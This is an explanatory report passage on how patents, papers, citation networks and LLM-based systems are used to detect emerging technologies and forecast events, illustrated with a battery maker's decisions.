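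For each signal, the JRC also reports which countries and organisations are most active. For example, China's share of papers on flexible zinc-ion batteries was 5.27 times its share of papers in all fields, while the EU's was 0.13 times its own share in all fields. This information could help the battery maker decide whose work to follow. The lists of leading patent holders may be less reliable. A Chinese wind-turbine manufacturer appears among the top ten in AI, advanced materials and digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems), possibly because company names were matched incorrectly.

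The list includes several rival battery chemistries, among them zinc metal and quasi-solid-state lithium, but not sodium-ion cells. This may be because chemists had been publishing on sodium-ion cells for decades before 2021. A measure based on the share of recent papers tends to miss a technology that has a long research history but is only now approaching the market.

Other signals on the list were no longer weak by 2025. LLMs had an activeness of 99.04%, because researchers had already rushed to study them. The list also includes mRNA vaccines, which hundreds of millions of people had received during the COVID-19 pandemic. Delays in the process make this worse, since the data end in 2023 and a dictionary built from papers up to 2021 cannot contain a term coined in 2022. The JRC has published similar lists since 2019, so a good test would be to count how many of the early signals grew and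 compare that with the terms it left out.

Some systems cover only technologies that are even better known. *Cosmos 1.0* (Gong, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia to map 23,544 technologies and related concepts, partly because Wikipedia gives each technology one consistent name. It kept only articles with more than 2,500 views in each of three years. The map can help a company find fields related to its own, but it leaves out technologies that don't yet have a widely read article.

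Experts who review a program's list can add information that the documents leave out. In the SKF project on electric vehicles, according to Porter and colleagues, workshop participants pointed out that city governments strongly influence which vehicles people may drive in their cities. Counting vehicle patents might not have revealed this.

### Citation networks and breakthrough patents

Topic models compare the contents of documents, while citation networks use the references between them and so can connect papers that describe the same idea in different words. The simplest network links each paper to the papers it cites. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work, so a program can find the link as soon as both are published. Co-citation links two papers that later papers cite together. These links take longer to form, but they reflect how other researchers came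 to see the connection.

Analysts look for clusters in these networks and treat a new cluster as a possible sign of novelty. Clusters change so much from year to year that a large share of them look new, as Rotolo and colleagues explain, so analysts add further conditions. Henry Small and colleagues, for example, required a cluster to be growing fast and to be new in both a direct-citation network and a co-citation network. Anthony Breitzman and Patrick Thomas began with "hot" patents, which are among the most cited by patents from the last two years and get most of their citations from those recent patents. Even this method can't identify a hot patent until later patents have cited it.

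Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, looked for breakthroughs in the wording of US patents issued since 1840. They reasoned that a breakthrough should differ from what came before and resemble what came after:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

One method measures the similarity of two patents by comparing their words, giving extra weight to words that had been rare up to the time of the patents. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent on an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". The phrase later became common, so a measure based on all patents to date would give it little weight, while one based on its rarity in 1888 reflects how new it was.

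Suppose a patent's similarities to patents from the previous five years add up to 200, and its similarities to those from the next ten years add up to 600. Its importance score is 600 divided by 200, or 3. An unusual patent that later inventors didn't follow might have the same 200 before it but only 100 after, for a score of 0.5. Raw scores are best compared among patents from the same year, because the number of patents has changed so much over time.

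The measure is useful to historians because it covers decades in which US patents did not consistently list citations, but it is much less useful to a company facing a decision. A sodium-battery patent issued in 2026 will not have a full ten-year score until 2036. Its similarity to earlier patents can be measured immediately, but this cannot distinguish a breakthrough from a dead end, because both can be unlike anything before them. To judge the patent sooner, the company needs a model that predicts its similarity to later patents, or its later citations, from what is known when it is issued.

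### Earnings calls and job adverts

Patents show what inventors have claimed, but many never lead to a product. In *The Diffusion of Disruptive Technologies* (2021), Bloom, Hassan and colleagues used company texts to find inventions that businesses had taken up. They collected two-word phrases that were new in influential patents and kept those that later became common in earnings calls. They grouped related phrases into 29 technologies, including cloud computing, then searched online job adverts for the same phrases to see where firms were hiring people to work with each technology.

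Inventors developed these technologies mostly in a few places, and the jobs then spread gradually to other regions. Early jobs mostly required advanced skills, and the average skill level fell as the technology matured. A company can use such patterns to judge how far a known technology has spread. For example, if job adverts for sodium-battery work shift from research chemists to production-line technicians, a rival is probably preparing to manufacture.

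The researchers chose their 29 technologies from phrases that managers had already discussed often with investors, so the study was not designed to give early warning. The same method would have more difficulty in real time, when many other new phrases in patents would look just as promising.

### Graphs of facts extracted by language models

Recent systems use LLMs to extract statements from documents as well as to group them. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* reports the largest such effort described here. The researchers, some of them at a Swiss defence research centre, processed 278,625 preprints and 9,793 US patent applications, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A small open model, Llama 3 8B, turned the text into "triples" of a subject, a verb and an object, such as "transformer; rely; attention mechanisms". After filtering,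 23.8 million triples remained.

The LLM was about ten times slower than a conventional language-processing program but extracted more triples. On a test set of 15-line passages, it produced about 15 per passage, compared with about 4 for the conventional program and 8 for human annotators. The researchers checked for invented content by looking for each subject and object in the original text. Nearly all were present, allowing for small spelling differences, but this check does not show whether the LLM connected them correctly.

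The researchers then merged different names for the same thing and built a graph in which topics are points and triples are the lines between them. They were looking for convergence, where separate fields begin to rely on each other. To measure it for a pair of topics, they divided the number of triples that involve both by the number that involve either. If 300 triples involve retrieval, 200 involve conversational agents and 100 involve both, the result is 100/400, or 0.25. A rising value suggests that the two fields are converging.

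From the preprints, the study named retrieval-augmented generation and conversational agents as emerging transformative technologies "as of end 2024". In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and gives an LLM the relevant passages before it answers. From the patents, the study named LLMs that write code and speech recognition that runs on the user's device.

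These choices were sensible but late, because anyone who followed the software industry would have known about these technologies well before the end of 2024. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation under that name in May 2020, and in February 2023 Microsoft gave Bing a chatbot that drew on web searches. GitHub put its coding assistant, Copilot, on general sale in June 2022, and ChatGPT made conversational agents famous that November.

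The graph changed mainly after ChatGPT's release, when several pairs of topics began to converge quickly. Some of those pairs had started to separate again by 2024, so a company that acted on every convergence would have backed some short-lived combinations. The researchers singled out the link between retrieval and conversational agents because it was stronger and had not levelled off.

LLM terms surged even later in patent applications, around the middle of 2024, about 18 months after they did in preprints. The researchers took this as evidence that preprints give earlier warning. However, patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months after the first filing. If the study dated applications by publication, secrecy could account for most of the gap, and inventors may have reacted to LLMs almost as quickly as academics did.

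The study's design also relied on hindsight. The researchers chose LLMs as their subject after LLMs had become important, and selected key terms from papers whose abstracts mentioned them. They then filtered out rare words using a reference collection that ended in December 2023 and drew heavily on that year's last three months. The filter was therefore more likely to keep a word from 2019 if people were still using it in late 2023, and would probably remove a word coined in 2024.

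The researchers leave it to future work to check whether the technologies they identified proved transformative. To test whether the method could have given early warning, they would need to rebuild it using only documents available in, say, mid-2020, use it to select technologies from all of computer science, and count its false alarms as well as its successes.

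## How are models trained to predict which technologies will matter?

In supervised learning, a model learns which early features tended to precede success in past cases, then scores new cases by the same features. For example, a model can be trained on older patents to predict a new patent's citations.

### Labels, features and dates

Suppose that at the end of 2026 the battery maker wants to know which of that year's battery patents will be among the most cited 5% five years later. Its analysts first choose a label, the outcome the model has to predict. An older patent gets a 1 if it reached the top 5% within five years and a 0 otherwise. The analysts then compute features from information available on each patent's issue date, such as the number of legal claims it contains, the number of scientific papers it cites and the range of technical fields it covers.

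To test the model fairly, researchers train it on patents from 2016, using citations up to 2021, and check its predictions for patents from 2021 against citations up to 2026. They leave patents from 2018 out of the training data because a forecaster in 2021 could not have known how those patents would stand in 2023. If the test goes well, they retrain the model on the patents from 2021 and use it to score those from 2026, so its most recent training examples are five years old.

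### Which technologies count as "emerging"?

No official record lists which technologies emerged and when. *Forecasting emerging technologies* (Kyebambe, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) therefore took its labels from new classes in the US patent office's classification system. The model used features of patent citations and identified up to 70% of a year's emerging technologies at least a year ahead. That figure is recall, so it doesn't account for false alarms. Under this label, a technology counts as emerging when the patent office gives it its own class, even if no one ever sells a product based on it.

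Other researchers took their labels from the hype cycle, a yearly chart of much-discussed technologies by the research company Gartner. A technology counted as emerging in the year it first appeared on the chart and as non-emerging in the year it dropped off. Ten years of charts supplied only 57 emerging and 48 non-emerging examples, too few to train a neural network well. The researchers therefore used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As the second improves, the first has to produce more realistic examples. A classifier trained on the artificial examples sorted 24 of 31 real ones correctly (77%).

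This accuracy should be compared with the 55% that a program would have scored by always answering "non-emerging", since 17 of the 31 technologies were non-emerging. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy runs from about 60% to 89%. Emerging technologies also made up a much larger share of the test than they would of a real search. The classifier caught 10 of the 14 emerging technologies and raised false alarms for 3 of the 17 others. At those rates, a search through 1,000 technologies, of which 10 were about to emerge, would produce about 7 correct alarms and 175 false ones.

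The label is a bigger problem. It classes cloud computing as "non-emerging" in 2015, when it was already a huge commercial success, and deep learning as "emerging" in 2017, five years after it had transformed image recognition. Technologies that never reached the chart are missing from the data. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish technologies joining the chart from those leaving it, which is of little help in predicting which will succeed. In a final test on the 2017 chart, it recognised four of the six new arrivals and missed 5G, but a forecaster in 2016 would not have had that list of candidates.

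### Two labels for the same patents

Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, show how much the choice of label matters. They counted a technology as new when a US patent first combined two particular classification codes, then tracked how many later inventions reused the combination for up to 20 years. This gave them 201,710 technologies. They described each technology's first year with seven features, including the number of early inventions and how many patents had recently used each code.

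The researchers took their first set of labels from the reuse curves. A neural network compressed each curve into eight numbers, and a clustering program sorted the results into three groups. About 69% of the technologies kept growing and sped up late, 28% levelled off midway, and 3% levelled off almost at once. The researchers had rescaled the curves beforehand, so the labels describe only a curve's shape, and a technology reused 30 times can share a label with one reused 3,000 times.

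The second set of labels came from clustering the technologies by three of the first-year features, without using the curves. A model given the same three features reproduced these groups with 99.96% accuracy, but it had only recovered the rule that created them. The groups were almost unrelated to later reuse. Their agreement with the first set of labels was about 0.04, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

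Predicting the curve-based labels was a real forecasting task. Researchers often score such models by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.914 with all seven features and 0.874 with only the year each technology appeared. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the year alone, at 86.9% against 86.8%.

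The year is partly informative because the data end in 2022, so the curve for a technology from 2019 goes flat after three years regardless of what happened later. Yousef and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten-year curves, using only technologies that had ten full years of data. The features then scored 0.661 and the year alone scored 0.621. They attribute only about three points of the fall to removing unfinished curves, and most of the rest to the shorter period, which makes the groups harder to tell apart.

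They also held out a random 40% of the technologies for testing, rather than those from later years, so the model could learn from technologies that appeared in the same year as those in the test. A company scoring a technology from 2026 has no finished curves from that year to train on, so knowing the year would help the model much less. The sample also includes only combinations with at least 20 reuses, so the model cannot predict whether a new combination will catch on at all, which is what the battery maker would first want to know.

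### Predicting which ideas will meet

Link prediction can train a model without a list of technologies that succeeded. Researchers extract concepts from papers, make each one a node in a network, and draw an edge between any two that appear in the same paper. They then take the network as it stood at some past date and compute features for each pair of concepts without an edge. They train the model to predict which of these pairs gained an edge within, say, three years. Once trained, the model scores the pairs that are still unconnected today.

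The most useful features often measure how many neighbours two concepts share. Suppose "sodium-ion cell" has edges to 40 other concepts, "dry electrode coating" has edges to 25, and they have 15 neighbours in common. One common measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the smaller total, giving 15/25, or 0.6. Concepts that share so many neighbours are likely to appear together in a paper soon.

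Sui, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics*, applied link prediction to 1.1 million papers. A language model extracted the concepts and recorded the role of each, such as method or problem. Their model then used the concept network as of December 2019 to rank about 2.05 million pairs of well-studied concepts that were not yet linked. Of the top 100 pairs, 72 became linked within 24 months. The base rate was 1.75%, and a simple rule based on shared neighbours got 23 right. When the test was run from December 2015, the model got 49 right and the simple rule got 30. Earlier papers had already mentioned some of these pairs together, but under variant names or without a recorded link. With such pairs excluded, the model got 50 right from 2019 and 36 from 2015.

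These are strong results, but a base rate of 1.75% means that about 36,000 pairs joined in the two years after December 2019. The model had to find 100 predictable pairs among them, which is much easier than finding the few that changed the field. Its latest forecasts are also fairly conservative, since 82% of the 200 pairs it ranked most likely to join after December 2025 connect concepts from the same region of the researchers' map of the field.

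A single paper can create an edge between two concepts, so popular concepts acquire many edges by chance. In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) used a stricter label for pairs drawn from about 7,200 patent codes. A new pair counted as an innovation only if it appeared on far more patents than the popularity of its two codes would explain. They trained a language model to compute embeddings for each code from the wording of its patents, and predicted that codes with similar embeddings would combine. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.940 on patents from 2024, when only 0.0025% of pairs counted as innovations.

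The wording can converge very early. Codes that first appeared together in 2023 already had unusually similar embeddings in 2006, on average. A company could use this similarity to choose which combinations to watch, but because it can appear 17 years ahead, it gives only a rough idea of when to act.

Two concepts that are often mentioned together may not be useful in combination. *SCoR* (2026) objects that an edge between them shows only that they receive attention together. One concept might build on the other, replace it or contradict it, and the battery maker would respond very differently in each case.

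### Predicting which combinations will be influential

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, added citations to the network to predict influence as well. They took 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics and used 21 million papers to connect them. A neural network received 141 features for each unconnected pair, 41 on the concepts' positions in the network and 100 on their citation histories. They trained it on pairs that were unconnected in 2016, with the pairs' citations by 2019 as the outcome. They then tested it on 10 million pairs that were unconnected in 2019, using outcomes from 2022.

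Predictions of which concept pairs would gain at least 100 citations had an AUC of 0.948. A single feature, the overlap between the two concepts' neighbours, gave 0.888. However, most pairs that have not yet appeared together in a paper never do, so they never receive a citation. A model can therefore do well on this test largely by predicting which pairs will appear together.

Gu and Krenn therefore ran a harder test, using only pairs that researchers did combine. The model had to separate pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, and its AUC fell to about 0.67. Given one pair from each group, it would rank the more cited one higher about two times in three.

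Their label also tends to overstate a pair's impact, because it credits the pair with all the citations of any paper that mentions both concepts. One microscopy paper in the data has 38 citations and contains 12 concepts, so each of the 66 possible pairs, including "neural net" with "point source", received all 38. Among the pairs still unjoined in January 2023, the model ranked "renewable energy" with "cancer cell" first. Gu and Krenn call this a very high-risk bet. The ranking may reflect the popularity of the two topics more than any promising link between them.

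*Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) retested Gu and Krenn's method on papers from three computer-science conferences. Half of the concept pairs in its data appeared together in a paper and gained at least five citations. More than a third of the other half also appeared together but gained fewer citations, so predicting which pairs would appear together was less help in distinguishing the two classes. After training on earlier years, the method had an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 0.58 to 0.61, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. GPT-4o mini, a small LLM, did about as well when given only the names of the two concepts.

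The best new system, in which LLM agents design the features and the classifier, scored 0.62 to 0.64 when forecasting a later period, in which many of the concepts were absent from its training data. It scored 0.68 to 0.75 when it could train on other pairs from the same two years as the test. Much of its apparent skill therefore depended on training data from the test period.

### PreScience: several forecasts from one set of papers

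*PreScience*, a benchmark announced in February 2026 by the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, covers more of the research process. In its four original tasks, models had to predict which researchers would work together, which earlier papers a team would build on, what the new paper would contain, and how many citations it would get in its first year. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an expanded version with seven tasks and about 98,000 AI-related papers. Models can learn from papers posted between October 2023 and September 2024 and are tested on those from the following 12 months.

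The researchers compared conventional methods with ones that an AI agent designed and refined over 12 hours. They scored the ranking tasks with nDCG, a measure that is higher when correct answers are nearer the top of a list and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Measure | Best conventional method | Agent-designed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will join a paper's first author | nDCG | 0.40 | 0.49 |
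| Which earlier papers the team will build on | nDCG | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Which earlier papers others will later build on together with the new one | nDCG | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Citations in the first year | Rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Among conventional methods, counting past collaborations predicted future collaborators best. It cannot predict collaborations between people who have never worked together, and Ai2 reports that no method in the original version could do this reliably. Citation forecasts were off by at least 4.3 citations on average, for papers that received fewer than six on average.

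To predict a paper's content, a model received the main earlier papers that its authors had built on, then wrote a title and abstract. GPT-5's predictions averaged 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real titles and abstracts, and 5.9 when it could also search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the earlier papers as the prediction scored 4.3. The earlier papers are a large clue that a company would lack, since it does not know in advance which papers its rivals will build on.

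The battery maker would probably care most about topic trends. The task was to predict the yearly change in each of 202 topics' share of papers. Extending past trends in a straight line explained 15% of the variation between topics, and a measure based on the authors' citation records explained 17%. For pairs of topics, straight-line extension did best, explaining 19%. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods on this task, so better predictions may be possible.

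### Rare successes and new terms

Early signals are most reliable when the outcome continues a field's existing work, such as when researchers combine two well-studied, closely related topics or past co-authors write another paper. They are much less reliable for predicting which of the ideas people pursue will become influential. In the original PreScience tests, highly cited papers were consistently the hardest to predict. None of these studies used sales or working products as labels, so a company would need further evidence before treating a high score as a commercial forecast.

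Forecasts for new ideas are much more accurate when the model has even a little history to learn from. For terms that had only just appeared in power engineering, the rank correlation between Sui and colleagues' forecasts and actual growth over 24 months was 0.29. With a year of papers to learn from, it was 0.66. The battery maker might therefore put a new chemistry on a watch list when it first appears and wait a year before ranking it against others.

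Predicting the size of a success is harder than ranking it against other candidates. Sui and colleagues report that their model for brand-new terms ranked the fast-growing terms of the AI boom first but underestimated how large they would become. Three corrections they had planned in advance did not help. The researchers attribute the underestimate to growth beyond anything in the training data.

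## How does a language model produce a forecast?

The models in the previous section learned from thousands of similar past cases, but many business questions have no such record. Suppose a battery maker wants to know whether a transport regulator will approve a rival's application for a sodium-ion car battery pack in the first half of 2027. The useful evidence is in the regulator's notices, trade news and the history of similar applications, all of which an LLM can read. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that text is most valuable when it contains information that has not yet affected the numbers, and finds no proof that LLMs extrapolate a series of numbers better than specialised models do.

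Anyone can ask a chatbot for a probability, but forecasting companies usually put the LLM inside a program, called a "scaffold", that takes it through research, estimation and checking. On a benchmark called ForecastBench, the best AI forecasters have probably caught up with superforecasters (people with a measured record of exceptional accuracy), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

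### From the question to a first estimate

The battery maker first has to word its question so that only one answer can be right. "Will the regulator approve the battery?" could refer to a provisional or a final decision, and to one car or every car. A better version is "Will the regulator publish a final approval of the battery for at least one passenger car by 30 June 2027?"

Ambiguous wording in a question can affect a forecast more than the choice of forecaster. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports asking two commercial systems whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. One took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. The other answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

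The system then searches for evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of an LLM research the same question independently. Each copy chooses its own queries and uses the results to choose the next ones. For example, a copy might learn that the regulator has requested more fire-test data, then look up how long such requests usually delay a decision.

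Earlier researchers had found that search did not improve LLM forecasts, possibly because their systems wrote all the queries in advance. On ForecastBench, Bridgewater's system had a Brier score of 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 with three queries written in advance, and 0.1140 when it could keep searching. The benefit was much larger in a live test in August 2025, where search results could not give away the answers. On the 64 questions settled by late August, the system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The live questions came about a year after the ForecastBench ones, so the LLM's own knowledge was more out of date.

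The next step is to find the base rate. If the regulator decided 40 comparable applications in recent years and approved 26 of them within the same length of time, the base rate is 65%. Choosing which applications are comparable takes judgement, since past approvals of familiar lithium packs may be little help in predicting the decision on a new chemistry.

Models can do badly without a good base rate. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 LLMs on simulated worlds, replaying each world 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of every event. In one simulation, the strategy game FreeCiv, the models read a report on a game in progress and forecast what would happen later. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, no model did as well as the base rate, which was the average for the same question in other games. The models had not received these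 averages, which a scaffold could have looked up. In another simulation, of a city, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate.

The LLM then adjusts the base rate for the evidence in the case. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting start-up Mantic explains one way to do this. The LLM describes several scenarios, gives each a weight, and estimates when the event would happen in each. For the battery, it might give an 80% weight to a routine review, with an 80% chance of approval by the deadline. It might give 15% to a request for further tests, with a 40% chance of approval by then, and 5% to the rival withdrawing its application, with no chance of approval. The forecast is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.70, or 70%.

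A model's written reasoning is worth checking even when its forecast looks sensible. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of one model forecasting whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The model gave 20%, and no meeting took place, so its Brier score was a good 0.04. But it had searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 election campaign, even though the forecast date was 11 June 2026. A manager who saw only the probability would not have known how old the evidence was.

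### Combining and recalibrating forecasts

The same LLM can give different answers to the same question, because its output is partly random and each run may find different evidence. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Suppose two runs put the chance of approval at 40% and 80%, and approval is granted. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while the squared error of their average forecast, 60%, is 0.16. The average forecast's squared error is never higher than the average squared error of the runs, though a single run can beat it by luck.

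Alur and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Asking another LLM to read the forecasts and produce a final estimate worked worse than averaging, because the LLM gave too much weight to outliers. Results did improve with a supervisor that looked for disagreements among ten forecasts, ran new searches to settle them, and changed the average only when its confidence was high. In the battery example, it might find that one run had treated a provisional approval as final.

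Combining runs of different models can improve a forecast further, provided that the models make different errors. Mantic's best mix of five forecasts used two from a model it had trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar predictions that combining them brought little benefit. However, Mantic chose the mix using the same questions on which it measured the improvement, so another mix might do better on new questions.

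The last step corrects a tendency in the probabilities themselves. LLMs often hedge towards 50%, which Alur and colleagues think is probably a result of training them on human ratings of their answers. Recalibration, here in a form known as Platt scaling, works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

For a forecast of 70%, the old log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the new log-odds are 1.271, which converts back to about 78%. Values of a above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, and b moves all forecasts up or down.

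This correction helps only if the forecasts are too cautious. If the regulator approves the battery, moving from 70% to 78% lowers the squared error from 0.09 to 0.05. If the regulator does not, the error rises from 0.49 to 0.61. The change therefore lowers the average error only if events given 70% happen more than about 74% of the time. A company should check this on past forecasts before adopting someone else's value of a.

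Alur and colleagues took their value of about 1.73 from earlier research instead of fitting it to their test. The table shows how the Brier score on ForecastBench fell as they added steps.

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Repeated search, one forecast | 0.1182 |
| Repeated search, average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with recalibration | 0.1076 |

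When they instead fitted the correction to another set of questions, recalibration lowered the average forecast's score only from 0.1140 to 0.1104.

Some of the test questions came from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On those questions, showing the system the market price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075. The battery maker's question probably has no market, so the forecast's accuracy is likely to be closer to the results without prices.

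Forecasts of quantities such as sales need a different correction. A model typically gives percentiles, and the outcome should exceed the 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. In FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded it 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical US measles cases, where outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead. A company using such forecasts to plan factory capacity could badly underestimate how much it might need.

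### Stronger models and training on past questions

Using a stronger LLM is often the easiest way to improve forecasts. Across Lee and colleagues' three simulations, the correlation between the models' forecasting scores and their general capability was 0.86, but it was 0.18 on the FreeCiv questions where no model beat the base rate. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which also used FreeCiv, argues that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. The game has sudden wars and conquests, so a forecaster who trusts a trend too much can do badly. But Lee and colleagues found that more capable models did better on the game's numerical questions at every horizon.

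A good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to an analysis by the forecasting platform Metaculus that Alexander cites. That is about eight points on Metaculus's scale, at its estimated rate of 0.9 points a month. A company without a scaffold could get much of the same benefit by waiting for better models, but the regulator may have decided by then.

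Developers can also train an LLM to forecast, using questions with known answers that the model has not seen. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task repeatedly and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. Suppose that in four attempts the model gives probabilities of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90% to an approval that did happen. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error, the forecasts score 0.64, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, for an average of 0.845. Training then favours the reasoning behind the 70% and 90% forecasts over that behind the other two. The reward on a single question can favour overconfidence, but over thousands of questions the average reward is highest when the model's probabilities match how often such events happen.

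Developers often break this property during training by dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, because the spread depends on whether the event happened. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the resulting bias. The formula implies that training pulls forecasts clustered around a correct 20% towards about 6%. In the paper's tests, dividing by the spread made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's favoured outcome was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

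Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen before a given date. On Metaculus's scale, where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general model tested. Answering every question with the previous tournament's base rate would have scored 22.3. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points, so it worked best when the model had good evidence.

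Ye and colleagues trained a model to do its own research and to forecast each event at several dates before the outcome. The battery maker would use a forecaster this way if it asked about the approval every month. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on new questions, many with more than two possible outcomes. The untrained model was only slightly better than giving every outcome an equal chance, which scored 0.771. The researchers swapped evidence between the trained and untrained models and found that training had improved both the search for evidence and the probabilities drawn from it.

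Afifi and colleagues also trained a small model to search, using 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Training cut its calibration error by 31%, and it scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model (0.254 to 0.256, where lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The researchers had chosen questions on which the market was undecided, and on the 104 most uncertain ones the market price scored 0.232 and the trained model 0.274. Training made the model's stated confidence more reliable, but the model was still worse than the market at telling which events would happen.

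Smaller training efforts may not improve forecasts at all. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes a model that took $1,670 and about 35 hours to train and did worse than Metaculus's basic bot on 35 questions. The test was small, but it suggests that most companies should improve their research and scaffold before training a model.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

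A forecast of the regulator's decision helps the battery maker prepare, but its managers mostly need to compare their own options. They can do this with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if something else happens. For example, they could ask how likely total sales are to grow by 10% if the company enters the sodium market, and how likely if it stays out. An ordinary sales forecast combines both cases into one probability, so it cannot help them choose.

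Commercial systems already offer conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a system that takes an outcome and a condition from the user and returns one forecast of the outcome if the condition holds and another if it does not. The system produces the two forecasts together to keep them consistent.

The difference between the two forecasts need not be the effect of the decision. Companies tend to enter markets when demand is strong, and strong demand raises sales anyway. Suppose strong and weak demand are equally likely, and the chances of 10% sales growth are:

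| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the market | 70% | 30% |
| Stay out | 60% | 20% |

Entering adds 10 percentage points in either case. Suppose managers enter 80% of the time when demand is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak. If they enter, demand is probably strong, so the correct conditional forecast is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If they stay out, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. The two forecasts differ by 34 points, more than three times the real effect of entering.

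A causal forecast predicts what would happen if the managers made the choice regardless of demand. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a proposal to build one from many conditional forecasts. In the example, the system would compare entering with staying out separately for strong and weak demand, and recover the 10 points. An LLM could easily repeat this for combinations of ten variables, but the answer will still be wrong if it omits an important variable. At least one company, FutureSearch, tries something similar. It offers a separate function for choices the user controls, which asks for a causal forecast, but the answer may not be causal. Nobody has published a study of how well this works.

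Models have had trouble even with ordinary conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on standard ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. They planned further tests in FreeCiv, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. A company that enters a market can't replay the year to see what would have happened if it had stayed out.

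The first large set of results, from Lee and colleagues at the institute, is mixed. They asked models to make forecasts about a FreeCiv game, revealed one true fact about what happened next, and asked again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of the change was often wrong, and on average the forecasts were no more accurate than before. No model was more accurate than a base rate calculated without the new fact.

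These FreeCiv questions tested conditional forecasts, not causal ones. To test causal forecasts, the researchers used a disease simulator and asked how many people would catch an infection if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in this comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This is encouraging, but the models were given information on how effective the vaccine was and how the disease spread, while the battery maker would have to guess how its customers and rivals would respond.

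Randomised experiments can be used to score real-world causal forecasts, because they compare similar groups that did and did not receive a treatment. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave LLMs the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, and asked them to predict the results. The results were already public, but had come out after each model's reported knowledge cutoff. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect from the other papers was used as the prediction. If monthly sales at different shops had a standard deviation of $10,000, an error of 0.053 standard deviations would be $530.

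Vivalt also found that the models' ranges were about as reliable as stated, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict. These results suggest that an LLM could help a company predict the outcome of a price trial in randomly chosen shops. They are much weaker evidence that it could help predict the outcome of entering a new market, which a company does once and cannot randomise.

### Scenarios written by language models

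The same models can draft scenarios. The battery maker might name two major uncertainties, such as the price of lithium and trade barriers between regions, and ask for a scenario for each of the four combinations of high and low. It could also ask for early signs that each scenario was coming true, and for ways its current plan might fail. A model can do this in minutes, so managers can reject weak drafts and ask for less obvious ones.

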